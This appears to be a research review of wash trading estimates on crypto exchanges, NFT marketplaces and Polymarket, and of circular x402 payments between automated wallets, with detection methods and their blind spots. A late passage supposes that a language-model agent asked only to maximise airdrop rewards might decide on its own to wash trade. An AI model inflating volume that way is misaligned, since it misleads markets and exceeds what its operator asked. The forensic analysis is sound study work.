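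Fake volume might also raise prices, as Zhou and colleagues assumed in their simulated stock market. Cong and colleagues found that when an exchange's wash trading was one standard deviation higher, the week's return was 0.63 percentage points higher, but the following week's was 0.42 points lower. This small effect may not be causal, since they also found that wash trading increases after prices rise. Aloosh and Li found that returns responded only mildly to wash trades on Mt. Gox. A trader hoping to profit from the price effect alone would have to sell quickly, and fees could easily exceed the gain.

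### NFT marketplaces

Most NFT sales take place on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow individual wallets instead of relying on trade sizes. They still have to judge which wallets the same person or group controls.

Das, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem*, counted a sale as a potential wash trade if the buyer and seller belonged to a group of wallets that traded heavily in a circle, or were linked by payments or free NFT transfers. They found 9,393 cases worth about $96.9 million, or roughly 2% of total volume on the four marketplaces where these occurred. They checked 100 cases by hand and confirmed them all, but one of their criteria was a common source of funds, which is close to what their detection program had already looked for.

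Almost half of this wash trading, by value, took place on Rarible, and most of the rest on OpenSea, which was 21 times Rarible's size. Wash trading therefore made up about 24% of Rarible's volume and 1% of OpenSea's. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens that Rarible gave its users for trading. *A Game of NFTs* put the share of wash trading on Rarible at under 3%, which suggested that users there had passed up an easy profit. If 24% is closer to the truth, they passed up much less of it.

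Estimates of wash trading depend heavily on the rules used to link wallets. An earlier study of seven popular NFT collections, summarised in *Beyond the Surface* (Tošić, Hrovatin and Vičič, 2023), tracked only the NFTs themselves and classed an average of 0.14% of transactions as wash trades. *Beyond the Surface* also examined seven well-known collections, but it traced ether payments between the owners' wallets as well, including payments that went through other wallets. It attributes 93% of volume in one collection, Meebits, and up to 25% in the other six to wash trading. These figures could be too high because some of the linked wallets may belong to friends or business partners rather than one person, while the earlier 0.14% is probably too low.

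Wash trading makes up the largest share of volume on marketplaces that reward trading. Besides LooksRare, Niu and colleagues studied X2Y2, which gave out a fixed number of tokens each day and charged a 0.5% fee, compared with 2% at LooksRare. They estimate that wash trades made up 84.2% of volume on X2Y2 and 29.9% on Blur, which they list as having no trading rewards. Their volume figure for OpenSea, 37 billion ether, is impossible because it far exceeds all the ether in existence.

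By number of trades, the shares are much lower, at 22.1% on LooksRare and 20.6% on X2Y2. The average wash trade on LooksRare was for about 112 ether, while the average for all other trades was less than 2. Someone who sells an NFT to their own wallet can set any price they can afford, and a few very expensive sales earn the same reward as thousands of cheap ones while using less gas. On Mt. Gox, by contrast, the median self-trade was for 0.01 bitcoin, compared with 0.62 for other trades. A monitor that flagged only bursts of small trades would miss most of the wash trading on LooksRare.

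### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Market | What it counted | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloosh and Li | Mt. Gox, 2011–2013 | Same account on both sides | 1.4% |
| Das and colleagues | Four NFT marketplaces, up to 2021 | Sales between linked wallets | About 2% |
| Tošić and colleagues | Seven NFT collections, up to 2022 | Sales between wallets linked by payments | Up to 25%, and 93% for Meebits |
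| Cong and colleagues | 26 unregulated exchanges, 2019 | Excess of unrounded trades | 77.5% |
| Niu and colleagues | X2Y2 and LooksRare, 2022–2023 | Circular and repeated trades | 84.2% and 94.5% |

Changing only the definition of wash trading can greatly change the estimate. Only 2,887 accounts on Mt. Gox ever traded with themselves, but trades among those accounts made up 32.5% of the exchange's volume. Someone who suspected that they all worked together could therefore report 32.5% instead of 1.4% from the same records. Aloosh and Li's broadest definition treats all these accounts as possible insiders of the exchange, but they caution that it is especially inconclusive because they could not identify the insiders with certainty.

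The incentives to wash trade also differed between these markets. Mt. Gox had few competitors for most of this period, so it had little need to look busier than it was. By 2019, hundreds of exchanges were competing for a place in the rankings, and LooksRare later paid traders directly. A conventional exchange can trade with itself in its own database for almost nothing, while a wash trader on a blockchain has to pay gas and usually a marketplace fee. The most plausible explanation for the very high shares of wash trading on LooksRare and X2Y2 is that the rewards more than covered these costs.

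All the trades in the table took place by the end of 2023, before many language-model agents were trading. Dubach's 2026 measurements of Polymarket are more recent but cover only trades with the same wallet on both sides.

### Programs that were following orders

Cong and colleagues report strong evidence that bots make most wash trades on crypto exchanges, and say a simple Python program is enough to make them. Some trading patterns also look automated. Amiram and colleagues found that the volume of trading between ether and bitcoin on the exchange ZB in March 2019 repeatedly jumped to around a hundred times its usual level at roughly regular intervals.

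Someone who writes a script to trade between two accounts on a timer has ordered wash trades, which is the first degree of instruction, and the program has not chosen to make them. In one large case, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare inflated its volume by $5.5 billion, according to *Competition and Product Quality*. The wider data don't record what the programs' owners asked for, so they can't show whether some programs started wash trading without being told to.

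The self-trades on Mt. Gox are the most likely exception. Aloosh and Li suggest that some may have been mistakes by trading bots whose own orders matched each other, which would be the fourth degree. The accounts involved traded unusually often, and self-trades made up only about 3% of the average account's trades. Customers typically paid a 0.6% fee on each side, so a deliberate self-trade would have cost about 1.2% for no obvious benefit. Self-trades were also more common when the market was quiet, which is when a bot's orders are most likely to match each other.

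The timing of the self-trades is harder to explain as an accident. They began as soon as Mt. Gox reopened after a hack in June 2011, and stopped suddenly in May 2013, after US authorities seized $5 million from its American branch. Unrelated bots would not all start and stop making the same mistake at once unless the exchange had changed how it matched orders. People at the exchange may instead have made some of the trades themselves to make the market look busier, then stopped because of the seizure.

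## Finding rings in the trade graph

Researchers can combine the trade records on a public blockchain into a trade graph, a network in which the points are wallets and the links are trades between them. A ring appears as a group of wallets that trade often with one another and rarely with anyone else. By one estimate, nearly a quarter of all trading on Polymarket up to October 2025 fitted this description. But honest trading agents could produce some of the same patterns.

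### Searching for closed circles

Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, studied trading from 2017 to May 2020 on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early order-book exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain. They looked for groups of wallets that traded in a circle and ended with the positions they started with.

They drew a separate graph for each token, with an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade, and searched each graph for strongly connected components. These are sets of wallets in which you can follow the arrows from any wallet to any other. If A sells to B, B sells to C and C sells to A, the three wallets form such a set. If C keeps the tokens instead, no arrow leads back to A, so the three wallets don't form a set.

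Circles can also arise by chance, so Victor and Weintraud kept only sets that appeared at least 100 times. To count how often each set appeared, their program found all the sets in the graph, removed one trade from every link, and repeated this until no trades remained.

The program then took all the trades within a set during one hour and added up how much each wallet had bought and sold. If no wallet's holdings had changed by more than 1% of the average trade size, it counted all these trades as wash trades. Otherwise it dropped the last trade and tried again. It later repeated the search with windows of a day and a week.

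This method found wash trades worth $159 million, which made up about 4% of trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. More than 30% of the tokens on each exchange had some wash trading, and about 10% of those on EtherDelta had almost no other trading. Most cases involved only one or two accounts. Victor and Weintraud chose strict settings and regard their figures as a lower bound.

A single outside trade can hide a circle from this method. Suppose wallets A, B and C have the same owner and usually pass 100 tokens around. If an outsider buys 40 of the tokens that B offered to C, only 60 go on to C and back to A.

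| Trades within the group | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Largest change allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 to B, B sells 100 to C, C sells 100 to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wash trades |
| A sells 100 to B, B sells 60 to C, C sells 60 to A | −40 | +40 | 0 | 0.73 | Not counted |

The outsider never sells to the group, so the program leaves that purchase out and B appears to have gained 40 tokens. Dropping the last trade makes the mismatch worse. The program therefore misses all three trades within the group, even though the same owner was on both sides of each.

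### Scoring wallets by their counterparties

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma et al., 2026) describes a method that can detect wash trading even when the trades don't form a closed circle. Traders on an order book don't normally choose their counterparties, so honest traders should trade with a wide range of wallets. Wash traders deal mostly with wallets that, like their own, keep opening and closing positions.

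They applied it to Polymarket, where each market is for betting on a question such as whether a certain team will win a title. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a "No" share pays $1 if it is no. If someone with two wallets uses one to buy 1,000 "Yes" shares and the other to buy 1,000 "No" shares, and the two orders are matched with each other, the owner spends $1,000 in total and is certain to get it back, but the market records a volume of 1,000 shares.

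The method first gives each wallet a score for closing positions. A wallet closes a position when it reduces it to

X ≤ 0.005 · M

where X is what remains and M is the wallet's largest position in that market since it last closed one. The wallet's initial score is

xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = Σₘ sᵢₘ · 1{Qᵢₘ > 0}

where sᵢₘ is the share of wallet i's volume that comes from market m, Qᵢₘ is the number of times it closed a position there, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A wallet that does 90% of its trading in markets where it closed a position at least once starts at 0.9. Closing a position a thousand times in the same market doesn't raise the score any further.

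Many honest traders also start with a high score. Sirolly and colleagues mention two of the largest traders in the 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, an earlier prediction exchange. These traders closed more than half their positions within the same second because they were doing arbitrage.

To separate such traders from wash traders, the method repeatedly averages each wallet's initial score with the current scores of its counterparties:

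xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ½ · (xᵢ⁽⁰⁾ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ · xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

Here k is the round number and bᵢⱼ is the fraction of wallet i's volume, across all markets, that it traded with wallet j. A wallet's own initial score ends up with a weight of one half, its counterparties' initial scores with a quarter, their counterparties' with an eighth, and so on.

The scores always settle on the unique solution of

x = ½ · (x⁽⁰⁾ + Bx)

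where x is the list of all scores and B the table of all the fractions bᵢⱼ. Each wallet's fractions add up to 1, so the averaging can't increase the largest error, and the factor of ½ at least halves it in every round. On Polymarket, 12 rounds were enough.

Finally, the method chooses a threshold θ for each market. A wallet is a suspect in market m if it scores at least θ and has traded there with another wallet that does too. The highest threshold at which wallet i would still be a suspect is

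rᵢₘ = min{xᵢ, maxⱼ xⱼ}

where j runs over its counterparties in that market. If the suspects really are a ring, little of their trading should be with anyone else. The method measures this "spillover" as

Yₘ(θ) = 1 − (Σ vᵢⱼₘ · 1{min(rᵢₘ, rⱼₘ) ≥ θ}) / (Σ vᵢⱼₘ · 1{max(rᵢₘ, rⱼₘ) ≥ θ})

where vᵢⱼₘ is the volume between wallets i and j. The upper sum is the volume between two suspects, and the lower sum is the volume with a suspect on at least one side. The method tries each value of rᵢₘ between 0.8 and 0.99 as a threshold and picks the one with the least spillover. It treats anything below 0.1% as equally good and takes the lowest threshold in a tie. If spillover is above 10% at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market. Otherwise it flags every trade between two wallets that both score at least θ.

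### A small market as an example

An example market has two ring wallets, one market maker and some ordinary holders. The ring wallets start at 1 and do 95% of their trading with each other and 5% with the market maker. The market maker starts at 0.9 and does 90% of its trading with holders and 10% with the ring. The holders start at 0.1 and trade only with the market maker.

In the first round, the market maker's score becomes ½ · (0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 1) = 0.545. The same calculation gives the other scores.

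| Round | Ring wallets | Market maker | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Final | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The market maker closed positions almost as consistently as the ring did, but its score falls because it mostly trades with people who hold their shares. The holders' scores rise, since averaging leaves the volume-weighted average of the scores unchanged, but the holders stay far below the lowest possible threshold of 0.8.

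If each ring wallet trades 100 shares and the market maker also trades 100, 95 shares change hands within the ring, 10 between the ring and the market maker, and 90 between the market maker and the holders. With a threshold of 0.98, only the ring wallets are suspects. Of the 105 shares they trade, 10 involve an outsider, so spillover is 9.5%, just under the limit. The method flags the 95 shares traded within the ring, or 49% of the market's volume.

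### How much of Polymarket's volume looked like wash trading

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to all trading on Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to October 12, 2025, which came to 29 billion shares worth $15.5 billion. The method flagged 24.2% of the shares traded. For 14% of the 1.26 million wallets, flagged trades made up more than half of the wallet's volume.

Flagged trading began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It was below 5% by May 2025 but rose again to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it made up 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other political markets and 3% in crypto markets. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades.

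Beyoud (2025) reports in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* that the researchers do not suggest Polymarket itself was responsible. The drop in 2025 might mean that Polymarket took effective action, or that wash traders changed their behaviour and the method no longer detected it. Outside researchers can't run the same test on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, because it doesn't use a blockchain and its trading data is not freely available.

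The overall estimate depends on the threshold for suspicious trading. With the same threshold in every market, the method would flag 29.2% of volume at 0.9 and 18.0% at 0.99, so even a very strict threshold flags a large amount of trading.

The method flags nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets, which were on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, whether Kamala Harris would win it, and whether Trump would be inaugurated. Spillover there was above 10% at every threshold. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, considered about a third of trading in the presidential market to be likely wash trading. Chaos Labs compared users' purchases with their sales and their holdings with their trading volume, so it may have counted some honest traders who bought and sold quickly. Sirolly and colleagues may have missed wash traders who were hard to separate from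 so many other traders. If Chaos Labs is right about the Trump and Harris markets, the estimate for the whole exchange should be about three percentage points higher.

These percentages count shares rather than dollars, and some shares cost a tenth of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election had the fifth-highest volume in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million shares, but those shares cost only $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of the shares.

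The problem may be smaller when measured in dollars. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) used a simpler indicator, which marks wallets that do most of their trading with a few others. The marked wallets were 17.7% of all wallets but accounted for only 3.9% of the money that buyers paid in the trades studied. But some suspicious groups traded expensive shares. In the week of October 28, 2024, one network of 1,028 wallets made up 70% of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets.

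### Testing the method without proven cases

There is no list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so nobody can calculate the method's error rate. Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence that the flagged wallets belonged together. In the network of 1,028 wallets, for example, they traced the money back to a wallet called "fengchu", which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within a few hours. The network traded 792 million shares and lost only $511. The method flagged 99.9% of the network's trading without using information about these payments.

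The flagged wallets also tended to close positions faster and with less change in price. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of those with a score of 0.9 or more typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those below 0.8. The price typically moved by less than one cent between opening and closing for 96% of the high-scoring wallets and 35% of the low-scoring ones. The method doesn't use times or prices, so these differences are additional evidence that most high-scoring wallets weren't betting on the outcome. They are weaker evidence of wash trading, because an honest market maker also tries to close positions quickly.

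Sirolly and colleagues also assembled 18 groups of wallets that appeared to belong together, based on payments between them, similar names and trading records. They compared their own method with an adapted version of Victor and Weintraud's that no longer required a circle to recur 100 times. The table shows four of the 18 groups.

| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Flagged by Sirolly and colleagues' method | Flagged by Victor and Weintraud's method |
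|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| MAY | 200 | 116.5 million | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The percentages refer to trading within each group. In the monasa group, one wallet repeatedly sold shares to three others and bought them back, using a new set of three each time. That wallet always kept some shares, so these round trips did not count as closing a position. Most wallets in the TwoTrade group made only two trades, as part of a triangle. Some triangles stayed open, for instance because an outsider took one of the orders. The wallets left holding shares started with a score of 0, which lowered the scores of the whole group.

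Across the exchange, the newer method flagged 80.5% of the volume that the older one did, while the older one flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the newer one did. The newer method is better at finding large and irregular groups, but an investigator would benefit from running both. The high detection rates for most of the 18 groups are somewhat inflated, because Sirolly and colleagues found some of the wallets by following the same trade graph their method uses.

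Separate searches for four simple patterns (pairs of wallets that trade back and forth, triangles, chains, and clusters with similar trade sizes) found trades making up about 14% of Polymarket's volume. The general method flagged roughly three quarters of that volume. But 57% of all the volume it flagged fit none of the four patterns, so either the method finds rings too irregular for the simpler searches or some of this trading is innocent.

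### Why another study found about 1%

Dubach's estimate for Polymarket is much lower, with a median of 0.97% across 600 markets in March 2026. Dubach counts trades with the same wallet on both sides, as well as trades in which the same two wallets swap roles in the same market within 128 blocks, or about four minutes. Polymarket has blocked self-trades since April 2023, so the role swaps probably account for most of the total.

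Dubach calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out slower reversals and any ring in which shares pass through three or more wallets without two of them swapping roles. When Sirolly and colleagues counted only pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes, their estimate fell from 24.2% of volume to 7.5%.

The two headline figures also measure different things: Dubach's is for the median market, while Sirolly and colleagues' is a share of all volume. Fewer than 10% of markets in the Sirolly data had any flagged trades, so the median there would be zero. The studies also cover different periods, and wash trading on Polymarket has varied greatly from month to month.

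Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) give a more recent figure in *Whether Is Not When*, a study of how well Polymarket's prices predict geopolitical events. They used the newer method to remove wash trades, and it flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied. But they calculated scores from those markets alone, which makes it harder to tell a ring from honest traders who happen to meet in a few markets.

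By September 2026, Polymarket's users had traded about 110 billion shares, compared with 29 billion in the data used by Sirolly and colleagues. Their estimate of nearly 25% therefore covers only about a quarter of that trading.

### When agents control the wallets

Programs already trade on Polymarket. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 wallets that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classified 760 as bots. None of the wash trading estimates separates language-model agents from people or from simpler programs.

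The newer method can tell a market maker from a ring only because other people hold on to their shares. If the holders in the example are replaced with honest agents that, like the market maker, start at 0.9, the ring's score rises to almost 1, the market maker ends at 0.91, and the agents end at 0.90. With a threshold of 0.90, every wallet in the market is a suspect, so nobody is left outside the group to trade with and spillover is zero. The method therefore flags all 195 shares, including 100 that were not part of trading within the ring. It would flag the entire market even if the ring did not exist.

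Polymarket was not close to this point during the period Sirolly and colleagues studied. Positions that traders opened and later closed made up about two thirds of volume, and only 13% of low-scoring wallets closed positions in at least half of their markets. The limit on spillover should protect most honest agents as long as they also trade regularly with slower traders. False alarms are most likely on an exchange built mainly for agents, where fast trading is normal and almost every counterparty is another agent.

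One remedy would be to change the initial score. Sirolly and colleagues suggest measuring how much capital a wallet ties up, and for how long, relative to the volume it produces. This would help with wallets like those in the monasa group, but probably not with honest agents, since a good market-making agent also produces high volume with little capital. It might be better to start by comparing each agent's wallet with those of agents that do similar jobs. If one market-making agent trades with hundreds of wallets and another keeps trading with the same three, the second deserves a closer look.

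Agents with different owners might also repeatedly trade with each other by chance. Victor and Weintraud give the example of a short-term speculator who sells tokens, quickly buys them back, and happens to deal with the same trader both times. This is more likely in a thin market. In the median market that Dubach studied, offers came from the equivalent of about 32 equally active wallets, but in a few markets one to three wallets dominated.

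Sirolly and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each wallet on its trading in all markets. Two strangers might repeatedly trade with each other in one market, but they are unlikely to do so in every market without coordinating. This argument is weaker for agents that run on the same language model. Such agents may choose the same markets, check prices at the same times and trade in similar sizes, so they could end up trading with each other in many markets, though they would still have to take opposite sides. The method would flag an honest group of such agents only if they did nearly all their trading with each other.

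Other evidence of common ownership may become less reliable. Sirolly and colleagues found that wallets in suspicious groups often had similar names and creation times, but a company that sets up agents for thousands of customers might also create wallets in batches and name them automatically. Payments between wallets pose a similar problem. Tošić and colleagues removed more than 800 addresses belonging to exchanges and mining pools before tracing payments between NFT traders, because these addresses send money to many unrelated people. An investigator would also have to remove the addresses of any company that provides starting money for its customers' agents.

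Profits and losses are another clue. Apart from fees, a closed group can't make or lose money as a whole, because one member's gain is another's loss. One group of 514 wallets, which Sirolly and colleagues call "Fantasy", made $1,347 overall, but the average wallet gained or lost about $17,000. Separate owners probably wouldn't keep losing that much to the same counterparties, but a single owner would have no reason to mind. This clue may also be weaker for agents, because the language models in Lopez-Lira's simulated market followed their instructions even when they lost money.

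Neither method works directly for automated market makers, and Victor and Weintraud leave open how to detect wash trading there. The pool is on one side of every trade, so the trade graph looks like a star centered on the pool, whether or not any wallets share an owner. An investigator would have to look for purchases and sales that cancel out across several wallets, and then for evidence that links those wallets.

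Even when a ring is obvious, the graph can't show how it started. In one Polymarket market, two wallets from the MAY group passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, always at the same price, until an outsider took one of the orders. If a language-model agent had controlled both wallets, an accident would be very hard to believe, which rules out the fourth degree of instruction. But the trades would look the same whether the operator had ordered them or had only asked the agent to earn as much as possible from an airdrop. If the trading stopped as soon as the airdrop ended, that would suggest the reward was the motive, but it wouldn't show whether the operator or the agent had decided to pursue it this way.

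## Circular payments among automated wallets

The largest public record of wallets said to belong to AI agents covers payments rather than trades. It comes from x402, a system Coinbase launched in 2025 so that software could pay for online services. Coinbase says it has processed more than 100 million x402 payments. But on the Base blockchain, about 85% of x402 payments went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group, so such totals don't prove that agents already buy and sell on a large scale.

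These payments inflate a published count much as wash trades do, but they are not wash trades, because nobody sells an asset and buys it back.

### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes a process that comes down to five steps:

1. The agent requests the forecast from a server.
2. The server replies that payment is required (code 402 in the web's standard protocol) and gives the price and the wallet to pay.
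3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer one cent and sends its request again with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that works for the seller, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. The server returns the forecast.

The completed payment on the blockchain is called a settlement. Agents nearly always pay in USDC, a stablecoin (a token meant to stay worth one dollar). According to x402's *Networks & Token Support*, the facilitator also pays the gas, so an agent's wallet only needs to hold the money the agent spends.

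None of this requires a language model. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that anyone can write a script that makes the same payments and leaves an identical record. The web request never reaches the blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorized USDC transfer. An outsider therefore can't check whether the server delivered a forecast or even existed.

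### Why honest agents look suspicious

Investigators often look for wallets that act at regular intervals, repeat the same amounts or share a funding source. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that honest agents do all of these things. An agent that checks a price every minute also pays every minute. A service that charges $0.001 per request receives thousands of identical payments, so the tests of trade sizes that work on exchanges would wrongly flag it. A company that provides wallets for its customers' agents may fill them all from one account.

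One test that still works is whether the money ever reaches someone outside the payer's control. Suppose a company's main wallet gives $50 to each of two agents, and they spend it all with one seller in one-cent payments. The blockchain shows 10,000 payments from two wallets with the same funder. The company is $100 poorer if the seller is independent, but if the seller sends the money back, the company can use it to make another 10,000 payments.

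A facilitator never returns money to the buyer, so an ordinary purchase has no return transfer. When money does come back, it often travels as a plain transfer rather than an x402 payment. Victor and Weintraud searched token trades for closed circles, but a similar search of x402 settlements alone can miss the loop because it leaves out plain transfers. Ling and colleagues also included the transfers that funded the payers and those that sellers made afterwards.

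They then put wallets in the same cluster if they shared a funder that dealt almost only with that group, or if their addresses shared a pattern that was very unlikely to arise by chance. As in the NFT study by Tošić and colleagues, they did not count exchanges and similar services as links between wallets.

### What 136.7 million payments contained

Ling and colleagues applied this test to payments on Base over 280 days, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They counted an authorized USDC transfer as an x402 payment only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. This gave 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, from about 492,000 wallets. Without this restriction, the count would rise only to 140.3 million, but the value to $772 million.

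| Category | Definition | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The fictitious payments averaged about 82 cents and the internal ones about 9 cents.

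"Internal" payments can be genuine. A company's agents might buy from the company's own service, or a payment platform might record its customers' purchases as transfers between its own wallets. Ling and colleagues compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's internal accounts, which may reflect real business but don't each represent an independent customer.

Some of the clusters may also be wrong, because a shared funder doesn't prove shared control. Moving every internal cluster that rests on this evidence alone to the unattributed category lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 84.98% to 72.38%.

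The unattributed payments may not all be genuine either. Seven people classified a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, and Ling and colleagues used the clear cases to train three statistical models. By majority vote, the models classed 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because both the people and the models relied on signs such as frequency and payment size, which can't reliably distinguish fake activity from that of honest agents.

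### How much reached an independent seller

At most $20.3 million of this economy is independent, because the rest is provably fictitious. Excluding internal payments as well lowers the maximum to $12.8 million.

At the other extreme, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to identifiable services. They matched recipients against the Bazaar, a public catalogue run by Coinbase where sellers list their services. Addresses in the catalogue received about $13.3 million, but nearly all of it came from fictitious or internal payments.

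The gap between $187,861 and $20.3 million is large because most unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue, which could belong to private services or ordinary people. Even the lower figure may include payments between connected payers and sellers, since the clustering could have missed some connections.

The number of listings in the catalogue overstates the number of sellers. Its 25,163 listings on Base used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234.

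### The largest loops

About 65% of all the payments came from three sources. One was a group of three wallets that paid themselves 27,089,029 times in November 2025. Together they made roughly 20 payments a second for about two weeks, then all stopped within the same two seconds on November 28.

Another source was a cluster called lnpay. Its 337 payer wallets, which had received identical amounts of $40 or $50, made 31.6 million payments to one recipient and none to an outside seller. The recipient took in $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to the wallet that had funded the payers. Ling and colleagues class these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining $6,917 went elsewhere. The operator advertises a payment gateway, so the payments could correspond to real activity off the blockchain.

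The remaining source, a cluster around a service called t54, made 29.5 million payments, of which 0.9% went to wallets outside the cluster. In a smaller cluster, ainalyst, four wallets made almost 8.9 million payments to one another and 1,139 to outsiders. A wallet in that cluster would return money to its sender 16 seconds after receiving it.

Other blockchains may have similar clusters. On Solana, Ling and colleagues counted 49.5 million payments using a looser definition. One recipient received 64.5% of them, and one wallet had provided the initial funds for 56.6% of payers. They did not sort the Solana payments into the three categories, so it is unclear how many were circular.

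### Why the payments cost so little

Ling and colleagues estimate that the gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. They based this on 39 transactions and gas prices from one day in June 2026. A larger sample spread over the whole period gave $142,996, because gas was cheaper during the busiest months. The facilitators paid for the gas. The operators of the loops needed some money to circulate, but got most or all of it back.

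Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, describe the cost of a fake payment with a simple rule. If w is the amount and ε the transaction fee, then

cost = ε, if the recipient is one of the payer's own wallets

cost = w + ε, if the recipient is an outsider

The average fee was an estimated 1.7 cents across the blockchains studied, where the median payment was one cent. At that fee, sending $1,000 to one's own wallet costs 1.7 cents, while sending it to an outsider costs the $1,000 plus the fee.

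The break-even formula for a round trip implies that even a small reward for a high payment count can cover such a small cost. Ling and colleagues call the count a Goodhart metric. They note that x402scan, a public index, ranks services by the number of payments they complete, and that some crypto projects use payment counts to promote their tokens.

A ranking by dollars can be just as easy to manipulate. Ramji and colleagues took 813 real buyers from a dataset of 66.1 million payments made between March and August 2026, and calculated what it would cost a new seller to reach the top of every buyer's recommendations. If sellers were ranked by how much similar buyers had spent with them, this would cost about two cents, because fake buyers could spend any amount with the seller and get it back.

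The paper's own rating method limits a seller's fake score to the amount its fake buyers have paid to services the real buyer already uses. Reaching the top would cost $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Like the test for circular payments, the method counts only money that leaves the group. It assumes that the manipulator doesn't control any of the services the real buyer already uses.

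### Payments around the clock

The time of day offers separate evidence, because it plays no part in how Ling and colleagues formed the clusters. They measured how strongly each payer's activity rises and falls over 24 hours. A smooth daily rhythm has the form

r(h) = m · [1 + A · cos(2π(h − h₀) / 24)]

where r(h) is the rate of payments at hour h, m the average rate, h₀ the busiest time and A the amplitude. The amplitude is 0 for a payer that is equally active at all hours, and it doesn't depend on the payer's time zone.

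Among wallets with at least 50 payments, the median amplitude was 0.79 for those that paid advertised services, 0.12 for the internal clusters and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. A payer with an amplitude of 0.79 is about 8.5 times as active at its busiest time as at its quietest, while one with an amplitude of 0.08 is about 17% more active.

The groups overlap, however. A randomly chosen payer of an advertised service has a higher amplitude than a fictitious payer about 85% of the time, and than an internal payer about 78% of the time. Some internal clusters may therefore handle purchases that people initiate.

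A daily rhythm in an agent's payments is a sign of human involvement. The rhythm appears when a person assigns the agent tasks during working hours, but not when an honest agent works through the night on its own. If honest agents become more independent, their payments will look more like those of the loops, and this test will become less useful.

Treating short-lived wallets as fake would also be misleading. Only about 2% of the fictitious and internal payers were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers.

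### The January 2026 fee

If people made circular payments because they were almost free, a fee should have reduced them. A fee from Coinbase, the facilitator for 63.5% of the payments on Base, came close to testing this. Coinbase says it announced on December 1, 2025 that it would begin charging on January 1, with the first 1,000 payments each month free and each additional payment costing $0.001. At that price, the three wallets that paid themselves would have owed about $27,000.

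The number of payments on Base fell from 43 million in December to about 12 million in January. Ling and colleagues date the largest sustained fall in the series to the day the fee took effect, when the daily count dropped by about 684,000. Hoang (2026) reported for a crypto news site in February that x402 transactions had fallen by more than 92%.

This fits with low costs having kept the loops running, but doesn't prove it. Large groups of wallets shut down within days of the fee, and Ling and colleagues do not separate the effect of the fee from that of the shutdowns. The operators may have stopped because of the fee or planned to stop anyway. The three self-paying wallets had stopped three days before Coinbase announced the fee, so a campaign could clearly end for other reasons. Their shutdown removed about 1.8 million payments a day, far more than the drop on January 1.

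The fee could also have driven away honest buyers and sellers. It adds 10% to the cost of a one-cent purchase and doubles the cost of a $0.001 purchase. Some activity may have moved to the Polygon blockchain, whose share of x402 transactions began to rise dramatically in January, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars. A study of Base alone would show that move as a decline.

A better test would compare Coinbase with facilitators that didn't change their prices. If circular payments fell only at Coinbase, while payments to independent sellers stayed steady at all the facilitators, the fee would be the most likely explanation.

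### Other estimates

Other analysts also find a large share of circular payments, though their methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Artemis, a crypto data company, flags wallets that pay themselves or cycle money between addresses. Four Pillars reports that Artemis's filter marked an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions as manipulated between November 9, 2025 and February 7, 2026, and 90.21% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that projects can't evade it, which also makes the figures hard to check.

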